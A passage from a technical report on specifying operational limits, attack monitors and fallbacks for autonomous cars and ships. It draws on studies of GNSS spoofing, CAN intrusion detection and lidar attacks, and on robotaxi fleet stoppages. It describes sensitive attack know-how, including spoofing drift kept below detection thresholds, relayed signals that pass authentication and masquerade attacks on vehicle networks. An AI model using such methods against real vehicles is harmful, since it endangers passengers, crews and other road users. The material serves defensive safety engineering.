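| Attacker model | Has a transmitter within radio range and knows this limit; cannot alter radar, charts or onboard software |
| Observable quantity | Distance between satellite position and radar fix |
| Threshold and duration | More than 30 m for 60 s, or 60 m at any time |
| Missing data | No radar fix for 60 s counts as over the threshold |
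| Response | Stop using satellite position, return to the track by radar and begin fallback; if radar is missing, begin the fallback for lost position |
| Distance used | 30 m threshold, 30 m drift, 30 m manoeuvre and 5 m radar error: 95 m of 100 m |
| Attacks kept out by other controls | Tampering with radar, charts or software: locked equipment room and signed updates, maintained by the ship's operator |
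| Evidence | Simulation and sea trials, including an attacker who adapts to the threshold |
| Reasons for review | New receiver or radar, changed channel, or a published attack that affects both position sources |

A complete ODD would need an entry like this for each limit, and a similar layout could work for the condition-by-condition declarations in China's rules for road vehicles. Most of the entry is easy to check by adding up the distances. The attacker model and the missing-data rule need more scrutiny because both assume that radar still works during the attack. If the radar takes its timing from the satellite receiver, one transmitter could disturb both position sources, and the fallback for lost position would have to keep the ship safe without either.

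## Detecting in operation that a limit has been crossed

An ODD monitor uses its measurements to determine whether the vehicle or ship is still within its limits. Under attack, it also has to check whether those measurements are genuine, even though the attacker may have chosen them to look normal.

### From readings to a verdict

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) built a monitor for a self-parking car. They began with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traced the events that could lead to it, such as the object detector missing someone in poor light. They used these events to decide which conditions to measure. They then gave each condition a unit and a range, with light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and fog as visibility in metres.

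During the drive, the monitor enters the current values into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities on its links. The network also accounts for how suitable the training data were and how thorough the tests were. It outputs the probability that the object detector is working correctly, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) uses the results of earlier tests in a similar network. Where a detailed map is available, Sun's monitor also compares the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with those on the map.

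A probability can fall gradually as the vehicle approaches a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that use this early sign to restrict what the vehicle does before its performance becomes unsafe. But a Bayesian network treats its measurements as evidence, so if an attacker makes a dark car park register as bright, the network will assign a high probability to the wrong answer. The parking monitor also checks no conditions that would reveal an attack, such as disagreement between position sources, so a designer has to add them.

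### Comparing position sources

If two sensors give different positions for the same vehicle, at least one is wrong. Comparing the positions will not reveal an attack if the attacker can shift both together or keep the difference between them within the normal error.

A car can check for satellite spoofing by comparing its satellite position with its own motion. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, compared the distance and direction between consecutive satellite position fixes with the movement implied by onboard sensors. They scaled the difference by its expected error and tracked how it grew and how long it lasted. A neural network turned these measures into a probability of spoofing, and the detector raised an alarm when the probability stayed above 0.6 for eight readings in a row.

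The detector was tuned on one set of recorded drives and applied unchanged to two others. On held-back drives from the first set, it flagged 0.27 percent of normal readings and took 3.5 seconds on average to confirm an attack. On the second set, it missed one of four attacks and took 19 seconds on average to confirm the others. On the third set, a single continuous recording with two attacks, it confirmed the attacks after 16 and 54 seconds but flagged 12.7 percent of normal readings. A conventional filter-based detector detected the same two attacks after 22 and 29 seconds with no false alarms.

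A car at 50 km/h travels 750 m in 54 seconds, so the headline figure of 3.5 seconds is a poor basis for a limit. Results also depend heavily on test design. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an earlier detector from the same team caught both attacks in the collection's third dataset within four readings. Both detectors rely on the attacker leaving the motion sensors alone, which is a reasonable assumption for an attacker with a radio transmitter but not for one who has altered the car's software.

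A vehicle can also check its satellite position against a camera. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) compares the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions with data from the front camera and the vehicle's sensors. The researchers tested the system by driving on public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, then altering the recorded positions to imitate attacks, including a slow drift while the car stood still. To save computing power, the system runs its vision-language model only when speed, turning or acceleration suggests a change of manoeuvre, so a slow drift on a straight road might never prompt a check.

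ESA's *NAVISP Demonstrates VDES-R Accuracy in GNSS-Interfered Romanian Waters* reports the most encouraging result at sea. It describes a trial of VDES-R, which finds a ship's position by radio ranging, without satellite navigation. Mobile phones placed the vessel inland while it was a kilometre offshore, but VDES-R's errors stayed below 10 m and its positions agreed closely with radar. The trial showed that VDES-R works during GNSS interference, but did not show that it can resist an attacker who also targets its own radio signals.

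ESA's *Final Presentation Attitude Control of Autonomous Ships Navigating in Ports* describes a system that combines satellite positioning, motion sensors, cameras and lidar. Engineers tested it in Trieste and Palma de Mallorca, including during satellite outages and sensor faults, though a spoofed signal would be a harder test than either.

Radar can fix a ship's position by matching echoes to a charted shoreline, but Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, warn that the match is often poor because tides move the shoreline, charts lack detail, and radar has errors. Many crews therefore don't trust the comparison. The channel limit worked out earlier assumes a radar error of 5 m, and the manufacturer would have to show that the radar is that accurate in that channel.

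### Physical limits and authenticated signals

A monitor can reject some false readings without a second sensor by checking whether a ship could move as reported. For example, it can reject a speed of 200 knots or a track that crosses an airport. This check suits the kilometre-scale jumps that Raymaker and colleagues counted, but it cannot detect a false track that a real ship could sail.

Simple rules can also flag data that no attacker has altered. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) searched AIS reports for suspicious patterns and found recurring ones in known trouble spots, including the Black Sea and the waters near Kaliningrad. The same rules flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data errors.

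Authentication checks where a signal came from. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered an operational service that adds cryptographic tags to their navigation messages, according to *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (2026). A spoofer can't produce valid tags in advance, so a receiver that checks them can detect altered messages.

However, a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times as well as the message contents. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay leaves the authentication tags valid but makes the satellites appear farther away. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) cites published relay and replay attacks of this type. Galileo is deploying a further service to authenticate the ranging signal itself, but it is not yet operational.

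The direction of the signals is harder to imitate. ESA's *Final Presentation “Cybersecure GNSS for Autonomous Mobility”* (2025) describes a receiver with several antennas that compares each satellite's expected direction with the direction its signal came from. Engineers tested it on the move in open, suburban and urban areas. The check would detect a single transmitter on the shore, because all its signals arrive from one direction. An attacker could in principle defeat it with several well-placed transmitters, but that takes more equipment and planning.

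Authentication is also limited for AIS, vehicle-to-vehicle messages and remote commands, because a digital signature can show who sent a message but not whether it is true. If AIS messages carried signatures, a ship that was a victim of spoofing would broadcast a false position with a valid signature.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Cameras produce too much data for anyone to write a physical limit for every image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines an ODD monitor with two monitors that learn from data. The out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image resembles the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the model's internal values or output.

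One study tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model made errors on about 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft was within a normal approach path, and the out-of-distribution monitor measured image properties such as brightness and the number of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the model's internal values with those from earlier correct detections.

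Together, the monitors rejected 48 percent of the images that caused errors, but also 39 percent of those that the model had handled correctly. An aircraft or shuttle could hardly operate with so many false rejections. Under the strongest image noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, so it let no errors through.

An attacker can defeat an out-of-distribution monitor with an image that resembles the training data but still causes an error. Dario and colleagues put adversarial attacks in this category. The out-of-model-scope monitor is better suited to such images, but they did not test it against an attacker. On the ordinary test images, it detected only a fifth of the errors when used alone. The misleading signs that worked against the small robotic car were printed text, which is common on any street, so checking for unfamiliar images is probably a poor way to detect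 them.

### Messages on the onboard network

Control units for braking, steering and other functions exchange messages over the vehicle's internal network, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN). CAN has no built-in check on who sent a message. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic for messages that arrive too often, in an unusual order or with implausible contents.

A masquerade attack gets past checks on timing because the attacker silences a genuine control unit and sends false messages under its identifier at the usual rate (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, 2026). The detector therefore has to examine the contents of the messages or the electrical properties of the signal. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) looks for the attack in the relationships between messages from different units. Research was slow to address masquerade attacks, which accounted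 for 7 percent of the work in an earlier review of 42 detection methods, compared with 86 percent for added messages.

Koltai and colleagues ran five detectors on seven public datasets from different vehicles, and performance varied strongly between datasets. They left out another method because the counts of correctly identified attacks and correctly identified normal messages were apparently swapped in its published results, which made it look better than it was. The method's developers confirmed the inconsistency, but other researchers had already cited the work widely. An authority should therefore ask for the raw counts, and for results from the vehicle model it is approving.

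In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested intrusion detectors against an attacker who adapts to them, using 3.5 hours of traffic from a real vehicle on a test stand. The simulated attacker knew how a neural-network detector worked and changed each data byte by at most 1 or 5, on a scale from 0 to 255. Hossain and Moriano tried the altered messages on that detector and four others, all of which had performed well on unaltered traffic. The changes caused few false alarms, but all five detectors missed significantly more attacks. They did not establish that the altered messages would still have their intended effect on the vehicle, so some of the missed attacks might have been harmless.

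### Drift that stays below the threshold

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys broadcast false GPS signals aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, at the invitation of those on board. The false position drifted sideways at 0.5 m/s, which could pass for an ocean current. The captain corrected the course to keep the displayed position within 200 m of the planned track, and these corrections took the yacht itself off the track. Once the yacht was 200 m off track, the researchers increased the drift to 2 m/s.

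They later ran the yacht's records through their own detector. Every 250 seconds, it compared the satellite position with dead reckoning, an estimate from the ship's heading and speed. The yacht's speed log was not working, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. The detector raised no alarm before the yacht was 200 m off track. It caught the faster drift before the yacht was 700 m off track in four of five runs, which differed only in when the first check happened.

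The detector missed the slow drift because it allows for currents and updates its own position estimate with each satellite position. The estimate used for the next comparison therefore already includes part of the false movement.

Over a few seconds, the false drift is smaller than the normal position error, so checking more often does not help. If the checks are too far apart, however, the ship can reach danger between them. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that the best interval was about 100 minutes for a ship that must stay within 3 km of its track, with one false alarm a month and false drifts of 0.1 to 1 m/s. Even at that interval, the worst attack had a 67 percent chance of taking the ship past the limit undetected. The risk was 90 percent for the yacht's 200 m corridor and close to zero with 7 km or more to spare, so this kind of monitor is suitable for the open ocean but not for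 a harbour approach.

Adding up small disagreements over time helps detection. Sabir and colleagues subtract the normal disagreement and a tolerance from each new reading, then add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. If normal disagreement is 1.0 and the tolerance is 0.5, a steady disagreement of 2.0 adds 0.5 at every reading, so the total reaches 5 after ten readings. A steady disagreement of 1.4 adds nothing, so an attacker who stays within the tolerance doesn't raise the total. The running total is only one input to their detector, but without it the detector found half the attacks in the first dataset and took 166 seconds.

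Motion sensors measure changes in position, and their errors accumulate, so a sufficiently slow attack can always stay within the accumulated error. A radar fix on a charted object or a radio range to a known station limits the total error. An attacker can still shift the reported position by as much as the check permits, and the earlier channel calculation allows for that shift.

### Threshold, delay and false alarms

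Sabir and colleagues measured the trade between false alarms and delay on their first dataset by changing one setting at a time:

| Setting | Value | Normal readings flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 0.5 | 0.45% | 3.5 s |
| Probability threshold | 0.6 (chosen) | 0.27% | 3.5 s |
| Probability threshold | 0.9 | 0.00% | 15.5 s |
| Readings in a row | 3 | 0.75% | 1.0 s |
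| Readings in a row | 8 (chosen) | 0.27% | 3.5 s |
| Readings in a row | 11 | 0.13% | 5.5 s |

At one reading per second, a rate of 0.27 percent would mean about ten false readings an hour, though several could belong to the same alarm. The strictest threshold produced no false readings, but the test was too short to show that false alarms would be rare in service. At one reading per second, all the normal readings in the dataset, including those used for training, would cover about 13 hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours of testing without a false alarm.

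Even one false alarm per 1,000 hours would be hard to manage. A fleet that runs 10,000 hours a day would make ten needless fallbacks a day. If real attacks came once in ten million hours, the fleet would face one about every 1,000 days. It would have 10,000 false alarms in that time, so an operator who assumed that every alarm was false would almost always be right.

The ratio of true to false alarms is much higher where interference is common. If a ship met spoofing once every ten hours, the same monitor would produce up to 100 true alarms for each false one. A warning of interference in the area is therefore a good reason to lower the alarm threshold. The lack of a warning is a weaker reason to raise it, because regional counts miss attacks on single ships.

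### Monitors that trust the sensor under attack

In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables both a system and its safeguard. The shuttle's geofence fails this way when it is checked against a spoofed position. The ODD monitor for landing aircraft could have the same weakness, because Dario and colleagues suggest a GPS-like sensor as its source of position. A false signal could then make a badly positioned aircraft appear to be on a normal approach path.

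Many of a ship's navigation instruments depend on the same satellite signals. A backup satellite receiver picks up the same false signals as the main one, and a satellite compass uses satellite signals to work out the ship's heading. The electronic chart normally shows the ship at its satellite position, and even the radar display may use satellite data to allow for the ship's motion. These duplicates protect against a broken receiver, but a deliberate attack is different from a random fault, as Bhatti and Humphreys point out.

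A position error can grow large without any attacker. In June 1995, the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. The crew and the autopilot continued to rely on the displayed position until the ship was 31 km off track, and it ran aground near Nantucket. Afterwards, manufacturers made the loss of satellite signals more obvious, and backup receivers became standard. Neither change helps when a false signal reaches every receiver and no signal appears to be missing.

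A specifier can look for common-mode failures by tracing each of the monitor's inputs back to its physical source. The trace should include clocks, power supplies and software, because two sensors that measure different things may still fail together if they share one of these.

### Emergency braking with false lidar data

Automatic emergency braking is supposed to protect a car when other driving functions fail, but its designers usually assume that sensor errors are brief and random. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. In an object-based attack, someone places physical objects where the lidar will misinterpret them. The researchers simulated the effects of such attacks by changing the list of detected objects sent to the emergency braking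 and adaptive cruise control.

Six driving scenarios were first run 120 times each without an attack. There were no collisions in highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles. When an attack removed the car ahead from the data for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. After the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, restarted its hazard estimate and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

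False objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs. In most of these cases, the object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car hit nothing, but a vehicle close behind might have hit it. When real detections flickered, the car repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4 percent of runs.

Simple safeguards helped without changing the lidar or the object detector. Emergency braking for false objects fell by 63.7 percent when the controller waited for an object to appear in three consecutive frames. But this rule also delays braking for a real pedestrian who has just stepped out, and an attacker who knows the rule can try to maintain a false object for longer. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut collisions with the vanishing car from 27.3 to 9.4 percent and added 6.8 percent to travel time.

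The percentages apply to simple controllers in simulation. The failure is easier to generalize, because any controller that discards an object as soon as it is no longer detected has the same weakness. The emergency brake was set to act when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, yet it acted in 6.1 percent of the normal runs, in which the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds. The difference between true and detected distances might explain this discrepancy.

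### Before a limit can rest on a monitor

The monitor must measure an effect that the assumed attacker cannot avoid causing. A spoofer who moves a ship towards a shoal changes the distance between the ship's satellite position and an accurate radar fix, so a limit on that distance can reveal the attack. A misleading sign in ordinary print has no known comparable effect, so the vehicle has to withstand the sign without relying on the monitor to detect it.

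The longest credible detection delay must fit within the time limit and leave enough time for a fallback, which the attacker may also be trying to disrupt. Sabir and colleagues' detector took 35 seconds on average in the continuous recording but 54 seconds to confirm one of the two attacks, so it would have exceeded a 40-second limit for that attack even though its average was within the limit.

False alarms must be rare enough that the operator leaves the monitor on and keeps responding to it. Evidence for this should come from long periods of normal operation where the vehicle or ship will work, because results for both the lidar safeguards and the network detectors depended heavily on the test conditions.

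The MASS Code requires ships to detect when they leave the ODD, but during an attack a monitor can do this only if the attacker cannot reach both the monitor and the function it checks. The monitor needs at least one input that the attacker cannot reach, and the rule for missing data must cover that input. If the manufacturer cannot show this, the system has to withstand the attack without detecting it, or another control has to block the attack.

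## Falling back safely when an attacker may be the cause

Fallback begins when the monitor reports that the vehicle or ship has crossed a limit. Every form of fallback depends on equipment, some of which may have been disabled by the attack that triggered it. The attacker may also be trying to cause the fallback, because a stopped vehicle blocks a road and a stopped fleet can block traffic across a city.

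### What each response needs

| Response | What it needs | What an attack could do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes | Alter the braking software |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering, a view of the roadside, and a map of places to avoid | Hide or invent objects, falsify the position |
| Continue with reduced capability | A second source for whatever has failed | Disturb both sources together |
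| Hand over to a remote operator | A working link and a genuine operator who is free to help | Jam the link, steal an account, cause a flood of requests |
| Hold position (ship) | Thrusters, position and heading | Falsify the position |
| Anchor (ship) | Low speed, suitable depth and seabed, room to swing | Falsify the position or the chart |
| Proceed to a safe area (ship) | Propulsion, steering, position and a free place to go | Falsify the position, send many ships to the same place |

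Stopping in lane needs the least equipment, so a vehicle can still do it during most attacks, but it can leave passengers in fast traffic. It may be acceptable for a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h on a quiet street, but it should be the last resort on a motorway.

Pulling over takes the vehicle out of traffic if it can find a suitable place. San Diego's transit agency objected to an expansion of Waymo's robotaxi service partly because stopped cars could block its trolley tracks, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A vehicle with false position data might mistake a stretch of track for a lay-by, so it should check the place with its cameras or lidar as well as its map.

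*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of remote operator to whom a vehicle can hand over. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, while a remote assistant interprets the scene or suggests a route and the ADS keeps driving. A remote driver can take over a moving vehicle but needs a stable connection. An assistant can manage with a weaker one, but the vehicle usually has to stop first. Remote assistance can therefore help a stopped vehicle resume driving, but it can't replace the stop. The comparison is based on reasoning about a truck route, without measurements, and Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving.

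For ships, Fjørtoft and Rødseth's *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* compares the operator's maximum response time with the response deadline. The maximum response time is how long an operator may need to understand the situation and respond correctly. The response deadline is the shortest time between the automation detecting a problem and having to start a fallback. If the maximum response time is longer than the deadline, the ship has to act before the operator can. The paper's indicative response times are under 10 seconds for an operator who is already watching, under 2 minutes for one in an ROC who is busy with other tasks, and under 10 minutes for one who may be asleep.

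An attack can reduce the time an operator has to respond and increase the time the operator needs. Suppose a ship must begin its fallback within 180 seconds of the start of a spoofing attack, and its monitor takes 80 seconds to confirm the attack. The operator then has 100 seconds to respond but may need 120. A jammed or slow link would lengthen the response time further.

Holding position suits small vessels with the right thrusters. *Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems* (Dittmann and Blanke, 2022) describes a 12-metre harbour bus for 25 passengers, with two rotatable thrusters that let it control its heading and move in any direction at low speed. To stay in one place, however, it needs genuine position data, because the thrusters would move it in response to a false position. The design also isolates faulty or compromised components and calls an ROC for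 help, but the paper was published before the vessel's planned trials, so it gives no results under attack.

### Why a ship in a narrow channel cannot simply stop

A car at 50 km/h can stop within a few car lengths, and its tyres then hold it in place. A large ship takes much longer to stop and can then drift. If it slows evenly from 12 knots to a stop in eight minutes, it travels about 1.5 km on the way. The ship also loses steering as it slows, because its rudder needs water flowing past it to work. With 100 m of clear water on either side and a current of 0.5 m/s across the channel, a drifting ship would leave the clear water in 200 seconds.

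Anchoring may not be a safe fallback. A 200 m ship on 150 m of chain can swing through a circle with a radius of up to 350 m, far wider than the channel. Under the international collision regulations, ships must avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow. If a false position triggered the fallback, the ship also can't rely on that position to keep its anchor clear of cables and pipelines.

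The specifier therefore has to plan the fallback for the channel before the ship enters it. On the approach, while the ship can still turn round or anchor, it should check that its position sources agree and that it could finish the passage without any one of them. Once it can no longer turn round or anchor, the safest response to spoofing is usually to continue by radar at the lowest speed that still allows steering, until it reaches wider water. An escort tug can supply propulsion and steering that an attacker inside the ship's software can't switch off. If the ship has neither a second position source nor a tug, its limits should keep it out of the channel.

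### When the attacker wants the vehicle to stop

In the summer of 2023, members of a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against the growing number of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports dozens of cases over a few months.

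Mission Local followed one group that stopped two cars in the middle of Steiner Street within 45 minutes. The activists said company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. If crews cleared each car that quickly, the group kept fewer than one car out of service at a time, on average. KQED reported that Waymo had about 100 cars in use at a time and that Cruise ran 100 by day and 300 by night. The protests were an effective demonstration but hardly reduced the service. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to expand.

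Neither company answered KQED's questions about why a cone disabled the cars, and neither seems to have published a change aimed at coning. Cruise has since left the robotaxi business. The simplest change, teaching the cars to ignore cones, would be dangerous. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, complained in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Its letter to developers lists failures to recognise and respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

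A better rule could distinguish a cone on the bonnet from one on the road by checking whether it moves with the car. The car could treat a cone on the bonnet as an obstruction on its own body and ask an assistant to look at the camera images. If the sensors still had a clear view, the assistant could let the car pull over. This would make coning less disruptive without weakening the response to roadworks, though the activists could then cover a sensor instead.

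A thief may want a delivery vehicle to stop in a quiet street, and a hostile crowd may want to reach the passengers. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to at least six Waymo cars, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Waymo suspended service downtown and paused it again during later protests. It is sound to use ODD limits to withdraw vehicles from an area before trouble reaches it, because once a crowd surrounds a car, it may have nowhere to stop that is safe for the people inside.

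The specifier of each fallback should therefore ask who would benefit from triggering it, how hard that would be, and how long the vehicle would take to recover. A stop that a passer-by can trigger in seconds should be easy to end, for example by removing the cone and getting an assistant's confirmation. A long lockout makes more sense after an attack that takes skill and access, such as tampering with software.

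### When a whole fleet stops

A cone stops one car. Two incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved far larger numbers, although nobody has publicly attributed either to an attack.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. From about 5 p.m., the cars sent far more of these requests than usual, and some waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

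The cars recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during those 11 hours. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to move the car in the rest. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so not all of these cars were waiting for an answer. Waymo's filing shows that the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, some by the same car. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. However, the company could not handle so many requests from the cars at once.

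The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported after a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has per car.

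The second incident began in Wuhan, China, at about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026. More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to police statements in the Associated Press' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis.

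Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that one passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. At least that car could still move, so it probably stopped in the lane because its fallback was designed that way, not because it had lost steering or power.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than had a driving software failure. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered a rule to stop in place. Baidu had not published the cause by early September. If the explanation is correct, an attacker who blocked that connection would also have stopped the cars, without touching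 them. The article also reports that a draft Chinese standard would require vehicles to handle a failed connection locally.

A third incident shows that cars use power even while they wait. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after fireworks in San Francisco, and some had to be towed because they had run out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. An attacker who can prolong a stop may be able to keep a car waiting until it no longer has the power to move.

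### Why a safe stop for one vehicle can be dangerous for a city

An engineer who assesses one stopped car can assume that traffic will go round it and that a remote assistant will soon answer. Neither assumption holds if hundreds of cars stop for the same reason. The shared cause may be a fault in the software version they all run, the loss of a central service they all need, or someone jamming satellite signals across a region.

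Remote help can fail when too many cars need it at once. Suppose a company has 500 cars on the road, and each needs help once in two hours of driving. Twenty assistants who spend a minute on each request can answer 1,200 an hour, almost five times the usual 250. If the traffic lights then fail, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the team can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so only about 200 cars are driving at any moment. Another 20 are getting help, and 280 are waiting for an average of 14 minutes each.

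More assistants would shorten the wait, but an attacker who can make cars ask for help may be able to increase requests faster than the company can add staff. It is safer to limit how many cars depend on one team and to withdraw cars before a queue forms. Newsday reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the San Francisco stoppage an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

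Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This deals with the backlog, but like SecODD's rule for widening an agent's authority, it gives an attacker a reason to forge the message. Each car should therefore authenticate the message and check with its own cameras that the traffic signal is dark.

*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the blackout also disrupted cellular networks. Waymo's own facilities lost power too. A single power failure can weaken all three layers of a fallback plan that relies on an assistant, a phone line for firefighters and a depot.

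If one transmitter jams the approach to a port, every autonomous ship there may begin its fallback within minutes, and space is limited. Suppose twelve ships plan to fall back to the same anchorage, which holds only five. The other seven must find somewhere else to go while their positions are uncertain and the traffic authority's radio channel is busy. The port should allocate fallback places in advance and keep a route free for tugs and fireboats.

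### Tightening the limits instead of stopping

Fewer vehicles need to stop if they can continue safely within narrower limits. A restricted operational domain is the part of the ODD in which a vehicle can still operate safely after losing some of its capabilities. The earlier formula for an adversarially-aware ODD can include it. Let K be the set of capabilities that the vehicle can still trust:

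ROD(K) = { c : S holds for every a in A(c), using only the capabilities in K }

As before, c is a combination of conditions, A(c) is the set of permitted attacks, and S is the safety constraint. Losing a capability removes it from K, so the domain shrinks or stays the same. K includes only capabilities that can be trusted, so a spoofed receiver no longer belongs in it even though the receiver still works.

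In the earlier braking example, an attack could hide an obstacle from the car for up to 1.5 seconds, and the highest safe speed with 30 m of sight distance was 38 km/h. If the car loses its long-range sensor and can reliably detect obstacles only up to 15 m ahead, the same calculation gives 23 km/h. The car can continue at that speed on a city street. On a motorway, driving so slowly would create a new hazard, so the car should leave at the next safe opportunity.

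A ship could have a set of limits for each combination of capabilities. The values here are illustrative, except for the 7 km, which comes from Bhatti and Humphreys' calculation for slow spoofing at sea.

| Capabilities the ship can trust | Where and how it may continue |
|---|---|
| Satellite position, radar and ROC link | Channels with at least 100 m of clear water on either side, up to 12 knots |
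| Radar and ROC link | Finish the current channel at 6 knots; enter no other |
| Radar only | Finish the current channel at 6 knots, then go to the nearest free anchorage |
| Satellite position and dead reckoning only | Open water at least 7 km from danger |

The last row doesn't help a ship already in a channel, because the ship can't reach open water in time. Before entering a channel, the ship should therefore check that it would still have a permitted way out after losing any one capability. Two capabilities count as one for this check if a single transmitter or software fault could remove both.

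Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow the envelope to vary over time, since different situations matter at different stages of a voyage. In a restricted domain, the limits also depend on which capabilities remain. An attacker who can spoof satellite signals but can't alter radar fixes therefore has a reason to disable the radar first, so that the ship relies on the false position. When setting the narrower limits, the specifier must assume that the next attack will be on whatever capabilities are left. A specifier who assumes a chance fault followed by normal conditions will set the limits too wide.

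### Deciding that it is safe to resume

A shuttle stopped by fog can resume once visibility has stayed above the limit for long enough. Normal readings are weaker evidence that it can resume after an attack, because the attacker may have switched off the transmitter to wait for the next opportunity, or may be faking the readings.

The vehicle first needs a reliable starting position. If its navigation system blended false satellite positions into its estimate, that estimate may match the false positions afterwards. The shuttle should discard the estimate and start again from a reference the attacker could not alter, such as a surveyed marker at a stop. A ship could use radar fixes on charted objects. Both also need to check their clocks after spoofing.

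The threshold for resuming should be stricter than the one for stopping. If a ship stops using satellite position after a disagreement of 30 m for 60 seconds, it could require a disagreement of less than 15 m for ten minutes before using it again. Otherwise, small changes in the signal could make it switch back and forth. An attacker could also cause repeated stops by turning a jammer on and off, so a person should decide whether to resume if, for example, a second alarm occurs within an hour.

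The checks that person has to make depend on the attack. After jamming, a sound position fix and a report that the interference has ended may be enough. If someone may have altered the software, a tow truck should take the vehicle to a depot, and engineers should save its logs before reinstalling anything. If someone has stolen an operator's credentials, the order to resume must not come through the stolen account, so a second person should confirm it over a separate channel.

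Requiring a physical inspection after every stop would be impractical. In San Francisco, it would have meant up to 1,593 visits in 11 hours, even though nearly all of the stops ended without a visit. Inspections make sense where there is evidence of tampering.

A fleet should also restart in stages, because vehicles with a shared fault could all fail again together. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. Baidu's service in Wuhan was closed for about four months and reopened in August 2026 only in some outer districts with simpler roads, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Starting in a smaller area limits the harm if the fault returns. But until Baidu discloses the cause and the repairs, outsiders can't judge whether the cars would now respond differently to a lost connection.

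### A fallback checklist for attack conditions

1. For each attack that triggers a fallback, list what else it could have disabled, and rule out any response that needs it.
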